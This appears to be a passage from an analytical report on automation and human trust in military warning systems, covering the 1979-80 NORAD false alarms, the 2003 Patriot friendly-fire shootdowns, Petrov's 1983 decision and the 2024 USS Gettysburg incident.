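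NORAD continuously sent a message to check that its lines were working. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip worth less than 50 cents failed in a multiplexer, the device that assembled these messages, and randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. As a result, different command posts received warnings of different attacks at different times.

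The map also shows that NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending to the other posts. Its own screens correctly showed no attack.

For each controller (a person or organisation), the analyst records its responsibility, its unsafe actions, and the circumstances and beliefs that made those actions seem reasonable at the time.

| Controller | Responsibility | Contribution to the event | Why it seemed reasonable |
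|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD's command post | Assess warnings and inform the other posts | Did not stop the false messages leaving its own equipment | Its displays showed no attack, and it could not see its outgoing messages |
| Strategic Air Command's duty controller | Give the bombers a chance to escape an attack | Sent crews to their aircraft because of one display | The instructions were to do so on any indication of attack |
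| The Pentagon's duty officer | Convene the command posts to assess a warning | Raised the conference to a level that set off an aircraft launch | It was a way to end the incident and inform everyone |
| The system's designers | Make sure that only a real warning looks like one | Used the attack format for line checks, with too few checks on outgoing messages | The constant message showed whether the lines were working |

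Hart and Goldwater thought sending the crews to their aircraft was prudent, because bombers have only minutes to escape and starting an engine does not commit anyone to an attack. This argument is persuasive for 3 June but less so for 6 June, when the staff already knew the system was producing false messages. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Strategic Air Command also waited 13 minutes after the 6 June conference ended before it called off its alert.

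Everyone at the command posts soon concluded that the data was false, which the senators took as evidence that the human part of the system had worked. The people involved did prevent anything irrevocable, but the procedures gave them few ways to act on their conclusion. The Pentagon's duty officer used a higher alert to resolve the matter, which caused an aircraft to take off.

Some weaknesses lie in the control structure as a whole rather than in any single controller. NORAD's spokesmen told the Senate investigators that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. NORAD had kept no records of these failures before June 1980, so nobody could have looked for a pattern in them.

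There had also been a precursor on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the reserve centre's showed 9,000. NORAD began a technical investigation, but six days later the duty controller at Strategic Air Command was still under instructions to alert the crews on any indication of attack.

An analyst using CAST would then move up a level and examine how the Air Force had bought and managed the system. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a program with eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, for the program's managers to move nearby. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had also directed NORAD to use a standard military computer that was not designed for real-time work.

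The evidence does not show that these problems contributed to the false warnings. GAO blamed divided management and unsuitable computers for the program's delays. It attributed the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 to procedural errors and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages, and found nothing to connect the alerts with the rules for buying computers. Hart and Goldwater also criticised the divided command of the warning system but found no evidence that it had contributed. An analyst who looks for problems at every level will usually find some, but still has to show that they affected the event.

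**Recommending changes.** NORAD added software that traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input. It installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and its commander in chief took over the release of outgoing warnings. The line check became an ordinary communications test with no field for a missile count. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct data before alerting the crews.

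### What the failed chip leaves out

The failure of a chip, which NORAD replaced, only partly explains the June 1980 event. With a new chip, the test message would still have looked like an attack warning with the number left at zero. Another faulty part could have filled in the number, and NORAD would again have been unable to see it.

Even the finding about the chip took time. Four days after the first alert, the Secretary of Defense told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Ford Aerospace, the manufacturer, later concluded from its own analysis that the chip was the cause, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the reason it failed. A chip that writes twos also does not quite explain why one display showed six missiles on 6 June or another showed 9,000 on 28 May.

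The most important repair was to remove the field for missile numbers from the test message, so that no fault could put a false number there. Engineers could make this change without solving these puzzles. The main practical advantage of starting from a safety constraint is that engineers can sometimes enforce it without knowing exactly how it was broken.

### The alert of November 1979

NORAD had experienced a similar near miss seven months earlier, on 9 November 1979, when test data simulating a Soviet attack entered the live warning computers. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to telephone President Carter when his military assistant called to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

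The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive considers this a distortion, because the data came from software that was testing NORAD's computers, and nobody could explain how the data reached the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

The false warnings of June 1980 were a weaker test of the human barrier than those of 1979. In 1980 the staff had three reasons to reject the data, according to Hart and Goldwater: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were receiving different data. In 1979 the same information appeared at several posts at once. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that it also looked like a real attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. Only the sensor check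 still gave the staff a reason to reject it. Their success in 1980 is therefore weak evidence that they would recognise a more convincing error.

After the 1979 alert, NORAD built a separate $16 million centre for developing and testing software, so that test data would stay off the live system. GAO expected the centre to prevent a repetition. It did not begin operating until 29 September 1980, too late for the June attempt to reproduce the chip's fault.

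Moving NORAD's own software tests elsewhere also did not cover every route by which test data could enter the system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describes a March 1980 trial at a new radar site that was not yet in operation. The system treated a simulated target from a radar as real, and NORAD convened a missile display conference, the first level of alert, even though the staff had followed the test procedures exactly. A broader constraint, that simulated data must never appear as real on a live display, would have covered both the software tests and the radar trial.

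There was some progress between the two alerts, since NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980. But the repairs after each event were tailored to the fault that had just occurred. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan criticises officials for blaming a chip or a person with a tape and being reluctant to admit organisational failings. The record supports his criticism of officials' public explanations. The criticism is less fair to the engineers, who changed the message format and the procedures as well as the part.

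### Agreement, speed and priorities

A method is more trustworthy if different analysts reach similar results with it. Researchers can test this for HFACS by having several people code the same reports and comparing their codes. Olsen and Shorrock did this in 2010 with an Australian military version in an air traffic control unit. Agreement was low for both the detailed codes and the broad categories, and also low when the same people recoded reports months later. Wiegmann and Shappell have reported much better agreement for aviation accidents, so training and the wording of the codes probably matter. Where agreement is low, an apparent rise in "poor supervision" may only reflect a change in who codes the reports.

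It is harder to test whether analysts agree when they use CAST, because it has no fixed codes to compare. Analysts also have more freedom, so one might include the contractors in the June 1980 control structure while another leaves them out, and they would then recommend different changes. If analysts write down the evidence for each link in the structure, a reader can at least see where they disagreed.

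CAST and other systems methods are often criticized as slow. The 1980 alerts occupied Senate staff, GAO and several contractors and laboratories, an effort no unit could arrange for every near miss it reports. A service could code all of its near misses briefly and save CAST for those that recur or could have killed many people. The 28 May event would have deserved a full analysis because of what the displays had shown, even though it lasted six seconds and would have been easy to dismiss on its own.

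Critics also object that CAST does not rank causes, so a program office with a limited budget gets a long list without priorities. Leveson's approach avoids ranking on purpose. If the false warnings needed both a faulty chip and a test message in the attack format, it makes little sense to ask which contributed more. This is a good defence of CAST as a way to explain events, but the program office still has to decide what to repair first.

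The program office can instead rank the repairs by cost and by how many different failures each would stop. Replacing the chip stops one failure, whereas changing the format of the test message stops false missile numbers in that message whichever part is faulty. The format change also presumably cost far less than the $16 million test centre.

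## Misplaced trust in the Patriot missile system

During the false missile warnings of June 1980, command post staff concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. In March and April 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot accepted false warnings of a different kind and shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Near misses had preceded these accidental shootdowns, and operational tests had revealed the same kind of error, so the Patriot record is unusually useful for studying why people trust a machine when it is wrong.

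### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output when the machine is not reliable enough to justify it. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the output when the machine is reliable enough. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the machine is in a given situation. A crew can be right to rely on a classifier when a ballistic missile is falling towards them, but not when an aircraft whose transponder is not working is coming in to land.

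Psychologists use the term automation bias for a common form of over-reliance, in which people let a machine's output replace their own checks. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls the opposite problem a "trust gap", in which people won't use a machine even when it outperforms them.

Relying too little on automation can also be deadly in air defence. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, describes how the Navy limits automation on its Aegis ships. Aegis can detect, classify and engage a target without human input, but the Navy requires a person to permit the launch, and a keyed switch can disable the launchers. Combat system operators told Montgomery that they did not trust Aegis to fire on its own, partly because they did not understand how its programmed rules interact. Montgomery argues that this caution is becoming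 dangerous, since a supersonic missile may leave a crew only seconds to respond.

To tell over-reliance from bad luck, an investigator has to look beyond the outcome and compare what the machine advised, how reliable it was in that situation, what the operator could have checked in the time available, and what the operator did. In the earlier example, a ship's combat system labelled a friendly helicopter as a missile. If the operator had fired when she had a minute to spare and a ten-second radio call would have identified the helicopter, she would have relied on the label too much. If she had no other source of information, and the label had been right in 999 of the last 1,000 similar cases, firing might have been reasonable even though it was a mistake. If she refuses to fire at anything, including real missiles, the helicopter survived because she relied on the system too little.

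Reliability is usually the hardest of these to establish. A manufacturer may quote one accuracy figure for the whole system, but the operator needs to know how often an alarm is right, which also depends on how many real threats there are.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a classifier examines the tracks of ten enemy missiles and 10,000 friendly aircraft. It recognises every missile and mislabels one aircraft in 200.

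| | Labelled "missile" | Labelled "aircraft" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Friendly aircraft | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| All tracks | 60 | 9,950 | 10,010 |

The classifier is right about 99.5 per cent of the tracks. But it raises 60 alarms and only ten are real, so an operator who fires at every alarm will be wrong five times out of six. The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

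(missiles × detection rate) ÷ (missiles × detection rate + aircraft × false alarm rate)

which here gives 10 ÷ (10 + 50), or about 17 per cent. If the same classifier faced 1,000 missiles and 1,000 aircraft, it would raise 1,005 alarms and only five would be false. Its design would not have changed at all, yet an operator could now believe almost every alarm.

The operator in the first case should still treat an alarm as a reason to check, because all ten missiles are among the 60 alarms. Suppose a different kind of radar confirms every real missile and wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten. That leaves 15 confirmed alarms, ten of them real. The second source helps only if it fails for different reasons from the first. Sending another IFF query would add little if the classifier had already counted the missing reply as evidence of a missile.

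The real ratio in Iraq was even more lopsided than the invented one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days of war. The board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot fire units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could be expected to happen.

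Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, a low rate of about one in 20,000, but those losses accounted for two of the 11 engagements (18 per cent) by US Patriot units. Neither figure shows how often the classifier was wrong, because the board's published summary gives no count of the false alarms that crews dismissed.

### How automatic mode became normal

When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it advised units not to use automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it. Hawley had worked on studies that supported this advice. Semi-automatic mode was suited to the aircraft Patriot was then meant to fight.

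Upgrades that began in 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. Intercepting them required automatic mode, which crews used against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Anecdotal reports from that war describe near misses in which automatic mode had problems classifying or identifying tracks and nearly caused friendly fire. Hawley gives no dates, units or numbers for these incidents. The reports can't be used to estimate how often the error occurred, but they were a good reason to start counting such incidents.

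According to Hawley, the Army was too pleased with Patriot after the war to do so. (The clock error that had let one Scud through was a different fault.) In 1992 he summarised the research on automation in a paper for the air defence community and argued, unsuccessfully, for caution with automatic mode. After the 2003 accidents he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened.

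This story comes from Hawley, and the Army Research Laboratory published the paper only in 2005, after the accidents. He also says that his field can predict the kinds of error people will make with a machine, but not when or how often. His broader complaint has more support. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown that the system misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training or the crews' written procedures. The report also quotes the Army's inquiry, which criticised the "rote drills" in training and considered Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

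Hawley puts much of the responsibility on the designers, trainers and commanders who created these conditions. Designers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether a person could do them. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at batteries and battalion command posts.

### The Tornado, March 2003

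In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's radar display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading directly for the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no answer and fired. The Patriot missile killed both airmen instantly.

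The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The classification criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, although the board thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as soon as it began its descent. Its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power with no cockpit warning. The battery could query the encrypted IFF mode but did not have the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

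The crew had about one minute to decide and little information to check Patriot's classification against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, so waiting might have worked. But it is hard to expect people to wait when they think a missile is about to hit them, especially when the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

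The crew did over-rely on the classification, in that it was much less reliable than they believed. They had little opportunity to find this out because their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. This evidence suggests that the misplaced trust originated mainly with the organisation, which had taught the crew to trust the classification.

The American finding was narrower. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and it attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British board agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the accident, but it also listed the criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the routing of aircraft as contributory factors. The longer list is more useful for prevention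 because some transponders are bound to fail in 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and it was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, which also complicates Hawley's emphasis on automatic mode. If a person took the final step, requiring human approval would not by itself have saved the Tornado.

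### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

Two days later, a US Air Force F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted his aircraft. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired at it, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. The attack was an accident because it destroyed the radar, but it was also a near miss because the soldiers nearby were unhurt.

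The pilot's warning equipment correctly detected that a radar was tracking him. The mistake was about whose radar it was, so the incident is a poor example of automation bias. It better illustrates how one side's errors can affect the other side's trust. Montgomery quotes an unnamed pilot who was relieved that nobody had been hurt but also pleased that one fewer Patriot radar could target friendly aircraft. Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot, had written that avoiding Patriot missiles was among his main concerns over Iraq, UPI (2003) reported after his death.

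Some Patriot operators wondered whether the targets on their screens were real, according to Robert Riggs, a reporter who was with the battery. Some of the supposed ballistic missiles did not exist, and others were friendly aircraft. If a friendly aircraft escaped only because an operator overrode automatic mode, that was a near miss. A record of such near misses would have been the best available evidence of how well crews were supervising the system.

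### The F/A-18, April 2003

White was flying back to his carrier on 2 April when a Patriot missile hit his aircraft near Karbala. Hawley described the sequence in 2017 as follows.

1. After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.
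2. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track. The system reported it as a ballistic missile, although there was no missile.
3. The tactical director at the battalion command post gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare to fire.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. With a target already on the system, standby was the only thing holding back a launch, and the first launcher to become ready fired.
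5. As the interceptor approached the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it began searching with its own seeker, which found White's F/A-18.

Standby was an improvised barrier with a serious flaw, because preparing a launcher also released it to fire. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Trust in the system can explain why nobody rejected the false track, but not why an order to prepare launched a missile. The launch resulted from confusion about the operating mode, which needed a different remedy.

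Central Command's account differs from Hawley's on several points, judging by the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

| Point | Hawley | Central Command, in The Washington Post |
|---|---|---|
| What the operators saw | A false track with no missile behind it | White's aircraft, which two batteries and the command centre all took for a missile |
| The order | Make the launchers ready | Launch two missiles |
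| Discipline | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director | Central Command found no disciplinary action warranted |

The accounts of discipline are compatible, since a board can recommend a reprimand that is never issued. The other accounts are harder to reconcile. Hawley wrote in his own 2007 report that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18, and his description of the accident does not mention a false track. The Defense Science Board warned that the data on these incidents was often insufficient to establish exact causes.

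The disagreement affects what needed fixing. If Patriot misclassified a real aircraft, engineers had to improve the classifier. If interference created the track, they had to deal with the interference and perhaps with a seeker that accepts whatever it finds. If the command centre ordered a launch, the lesson about the word "ready" no longer applies. Horowitz and colleagues write that operators had the final decision to fire in both 2003 accidents, which fits the British account of the Tornado but not Hawley's account of the F/A-18.

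Central Command also described how the operators grew more confident as the reports from the two batteries and the command centre appeared to confirm one another. But the batteries used the same kind of radar, and the command centre had already accepted the first battery's report when the second battery detected the track. If the same interference or software fault affected both batteries, the second report was much weaker evidence than the operators supposed.

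The Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

### Repairs and later tests

After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from an Air Force controller. This made another mistaken launch unlikely, but it also made Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much damage the restriction would have allowed. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

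The Army later replaced the standby practice with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement, so crews can make their launchers ready without releasing them to fire. This corrects the flaw that Hawley identifies in the F/A-18 accident, but it would not prevent a mistaken engagement if the crew believed a false label and consented.

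To address that problem, the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught trainees to query the system about its classifications. The British recommended an IFF check between each aircraft and a controller after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail. These measures are worth adopting alongside the training because they would protect an aircraft even if a Patriot crew had learned nothing from 2003.

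The Army made slower progress on expertise. Hawley's team tested a new training course in which crews from an operational unit practised difficult cases under expert instructors. The results were positive and the Army bought extra training equipment, but it did little to reorganise its courses around this kind of practice. The Pentagon's director of operational testing, whose office was not promoting Hawley's course, then reported that operators in a recent Patriot trial had needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The Army's personnel system also reassigned operators before they could become proficient.

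In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. Mistakenly engaging a simulated aircraft endangers nobody, so these test incidents are precursors rather than near misses. Hawley gives no figures, and he had spent years arguing for training reforms that the Army had not adopted. But his laboratory had helped to evaluate such tests, and his description fits crews who can perform a drill but have not learned when to doubt the system. Without a count of test errors for each software version, it is impossible to say whether the repairs reduced such errors.

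### Petrov's decision to disbelieve

Stanislav Petrov made the opposite choice during a near miss in September 1983. He was the watch officer responsible for alerting the Soviet leadership to an American attack when a satellite warning system called Oko registered five missile launches. The system gave the warning its highest level of confidence, a siren sounded, and a large red screen flashed the word "launch". Petrov correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

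Petrov later said he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds of a real attack at 50–50, as Horowitz and colleagues recount. By that estimate, reporting a malfunction would be wrong half the time. His decision is easier to defend on other grounds. He said in interviews that five missiles seemed far too few for the start of a nuclear war, and this evidence did not depend on the confidence level Oko reported. Surprise attacks were also very rare compared with a satellite system's opportunities for error, so the base rate favoured doubt. And a false report of an attack could have led to an irreversible response.

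The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less reason than Petrov to doubt the warning. They were at war, they believed the missile was coming for them, and an attack by a single anti-radiation missile was plausible. Telling them to be as skeptical as Petrov would have been poor advice unless someone also gave them better information and explained when Patriot was likely to be wrong.

Petrov's success, like the staff's in 1980, is weak evidence that people will catch the next false warning, since another officer in his place might have passed the warning on. People remember Petrov partly because he was right. If an officer had dismissed a real attack, people would have cited the case as a reason to remove human judgement.

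### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments avoid some of this difficulty, because researchers can give many people the same faulty advice. In flight simulations reported by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999, some participants had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid, while others had none. Those with the aid made more mistakes. They missed problems the aid did not report, and they followed its advice even when their training and other instruments contradicted it. Missed problems are harder for an investigator to find than wrongly followed advice, because no alarm shows when they occurred.

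People can also abandon a machine too quickly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in forecasting experiments, summarised by Horowitz and colleagues, that people preferred a human forecaster even after seeing an algorithm do better, and that they lost confidence faster after an algorithm's mistake than after a person's. A unit that has had a near miss may therefore go from trusting every alarm to trusting none. It is less clear whether soldiers behave this way with weapons. Schneider and MacDonald surveyed the controllers who direct air strikes for ground troops and found that they tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones, but other military personnel dispute that this reflects practice.

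Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to the Patriot operator's in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Some participants received advice from a human and others from an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent the adviser sounded. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and the description of the adviser also affected the answers.

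If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on a new system might increase over-reliance, since it could give crews enough knowledge to feel confident but not enough to recognise the exceptions. Hawley's criticism of Patriot training is consistent with this. The study offers only indirect support, because its participants were members of the public with no commander giving orders, and a wrong answer could not kill anyone.

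### What one decision reveals about trust

Recordings show whether an operator followed a machine's advice, but not why. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have trusted the system completely, or they may have had doubts and followed the rules of engagement anyway. More training on the system's weaknesses would help in the first case, but in the second the Army would need to change the rules.

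Even a clear case of mistaken acceptance is weak evidence of an operator's general habits. In another invented example, two operators each receive 100 correct recommendations and ten wrong ones. The first accepts all 110. The second accepts 95 of the correct ones and two of the wrong ones, and is plainly the better judge. An investigator who examines only one of the two mistakes they share would record for both operators that the machine was wrong and the operator agreed. Similarly, an operator who rejects everything would look as perceptive as Petrov in any single false alarm.

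Telling these operators apart requires records of ordinary decisions, including those where the machine was right and nothing happened. Real operations rarely provide enough wrong recommendations, but instructors can insert them into exercises without warning the crew. The Defense Science Board, as quoted by Hawley, similarly called for Patriot training with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises". The Army could also use such exercises to measure trust by varying how often the machine is wrong and recording whether the crews' reliance on it changes accordingly.

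## Identification failures in the Red Sea in 2024

On the night of 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets over the Red Sea. One missile destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet in an accident that both crew members survived by ejecting. A second missile narrowly missed another Super Hornet, and the ship tracked a third jet as a possible threat without firing at it. Most of the known equipment faults were on the ship, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado got no reply to their IFF query because the aircraft's equipment had failed.

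The Gettysburg belonged to the strike group of the carrier Harry S. Truman. The Navy released its investigation a year later and blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when something looks wrong. The heavily redacted 152-page report itself also describes a long series of equipment faults.

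### How a ship recognises a friendly jet

A ship's radar shows where an object is and how it is moving, but not whose it is. The Gettysburg's combat system, Aegis, relied on other equipment for that.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) was the most direct means of identification. Its current military version, Mode 5, uses a coded query. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the ship sends this query automatically before any missile launch, and that the system will not fire at an aircraft that answers correctly.

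Link 16 is a radio data network on which ships and aircraft share positions, tracks and instructions. Each aircraft on it transmits its own location and identity without being queried, and the ship's computer then has to match that message to the radar track in the same place.

The ship also had the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar and IFF measurements from several ships and aircraft into one shared set of tracks. One contributor is the E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that flies above the group. *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes how the network works.

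The computer attaches an identity to a track, so the identity can be lost along with the track. If the radar loses a jet and finds it again, the computer may open a new track, and the jet then has to be identified a second time. This usually causes no trouble as long as IFF and Link 16 are working.

IFF and Link 16 can show that an aircraft is friendly, but not that it is hostile. An aircraft that neither recognises is "unknown". However, Eyer writes that during an attack the defending ships must destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under that rule, a fault that hides a friendly aircraft's reply puts that aircraft at risk of being shot down.

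### The night of 21 December

Air Force Times has the most detailed published chronology. It gives the launch times in Greenwich Mean Time, and the times for earlier that evening appear to be in GMT too. Accounts differ on the date because it was already 22 December in the Red Sea at the time of the launches.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 December | The Gettysburg joins the Truman in the region |
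| 21 December, about 5 p.m. | The strike group launches its first planned strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| Evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some strike jets to air defence |
| Late evening | The jets head back to the carrier; the Gettysburg's watch team changes; a helicopter lands on the cruiser |
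| 11:25 p.m. | The cruiser fires at the first jet; the strike group's lawyer notices friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile; someone calls "Stop shooting at us" on a voice circuit |
| By 11:26 p.m. | The cruiser has fired at the second jet |
| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to stop firing |

Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the ships and jets had spent several hours fighting off missiles and drones. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the reassignment of the strike jets had surprised him, and he had called his superiors to voice concern. His crew now had to track more friendly aircraft than originally planned.

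The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had taken no part in planning the strikes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigation as finding that the cruiser's watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the jets came back, and observers on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. When more objects appeared on their screens, marked "unknown" and approaching the carrier, the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

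### The faults and who knew about them

Link 16 had been performing badly for weeks and failed repeatedly in the hours before the launches. According to the passages quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the IFF system sometimes displayed old replies or left out Mode 5 replies. At other times it failed to match replies to the tracks from CEC, or displayed tracks that spiralled. The Hawkeye's radar also had problems that night.

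The Gettysburg also kept much of its main radar off until shortly before it fired, because a helicopter was landing. Cruisers normally do this to avoid harming the helicopter, but it removed another source of information when the crew needed it.

The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF and radar malfunctions listed in the same article. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats a claim that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. The figure is third-hand and may be wrong, but if it is roughly right, the crew probably treated IFF faults as routine by then.

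The investigators also found that the people on watch did not know IFF was malfunctioning. They had just taken over from the previous watch, according to The Washington Times (2025), and nobody had told them. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

In a hypothetical example, a friendly jet answers 98 out of 100 queries when the ship's equipment works, and a missile never answers. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a fault hides half of the replies, the friendly jet appears silent 51 times out of 100, and a missing reply is only about twice as likely from a missile. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator has to know about the fault to judge how strongly a missing reply suggests a missile.

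Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). This resembles the over-reliance of the Patriot crews, but it is unfair to expect people to distrust a system when nobody has told them about its faults. An equipment check at every change of watch would help, as would a display that warns the crew when aircraft already known to be friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter, stop showing up as friendly.

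Eyer makes the more serious allegation that the Navy's engineers delivered the ship's software with known faults and did not tell the crew. He wrote before the investigation came out and relied on unnamed sources. In his account, the software delayed Link 16 identity messages, Mode 5 replies and reports from the electronic warfare team. He says one operator got a correct Mode 5 reply from the first jet, but the ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and somebody labelled the jet a missile when the radar found it again. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer.

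The published findings include defects in the ship's IFF and in its handling of Link 16 identity messages, which supports part of this account. They do not establish that anyone withheld a list of known faults. If Eyer is right about the two operators, the ship had identified the jet correctly twice, and repairing the IFF receiver alone would not have been enough.

### Seven days out of 45

The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The two ships had been apart for nearly 60 per cent of their time under way. Before the deployment, the Navy had cut joint training from a planned ten days to two because it was short of refuelling ships on the US East Coast. An official from the strike group told investigators that two days had left no time to try another approach when something didn't work.

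More time together would plausibly have helped. A crew that has watched the same squadrons land night after night learns their usual speed, height and route, and can recognise a returning jet even without an IFF reply. It also learns whom to call when a track looks odd. But the seven-day figure would be stronger evidence if the Navy had published the equivalent for other cruisers. If those cruisers also spent most of their time away from their carriers without shooting down friendly aircraft, the separation explains less than it seems to.

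The ship had also passed its pre-deployment assessments. Eyer, again relying on unnamed sources, claims that its performance would have counted as a failure as recently as the 2000s, and that the Navy certified the ship anyway because it had too few to meet demand. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators believed watch teams across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, but "failed to apply formal forceful backup" despite having trained and been certified in it. The certification was therefore poor evidence of how the crew would behave in combat.

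### Almost five minutes without a cease-fire

After the first report of the engagement, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship by 11:26, so most of that delay came after the second launch. An order could have protected the second jet only if it came within about a minute, or while the ship could still abort the missile. The third jet and any other returning aircraft were at risk for the rest of the delay.

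Investigators found that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. That would have been hard, because his staff had about a minute to hear the call for help, believe it and get an order through to the cruiser, knowing that a real missile might be on its way. Some people did call for the cruiser to cease fire, but its crew either ignored the calls or did not hear them.

The group used what the Navy calls command by negation, in which a subordinate commander acts on his own judgement unless a superior overrules him. This made a superior's silence dangerous because, as in Patriot's automatic mode, an engagement continues if the supervisor does nothing.

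The Navy also has a code word, "Bittersweet", for suspected friendly fire. It can save lives only if people use it while they are still unsure and commanders tolerate some false alarms. Exercises could measure how long a crew takes to stop firing after hearing it.

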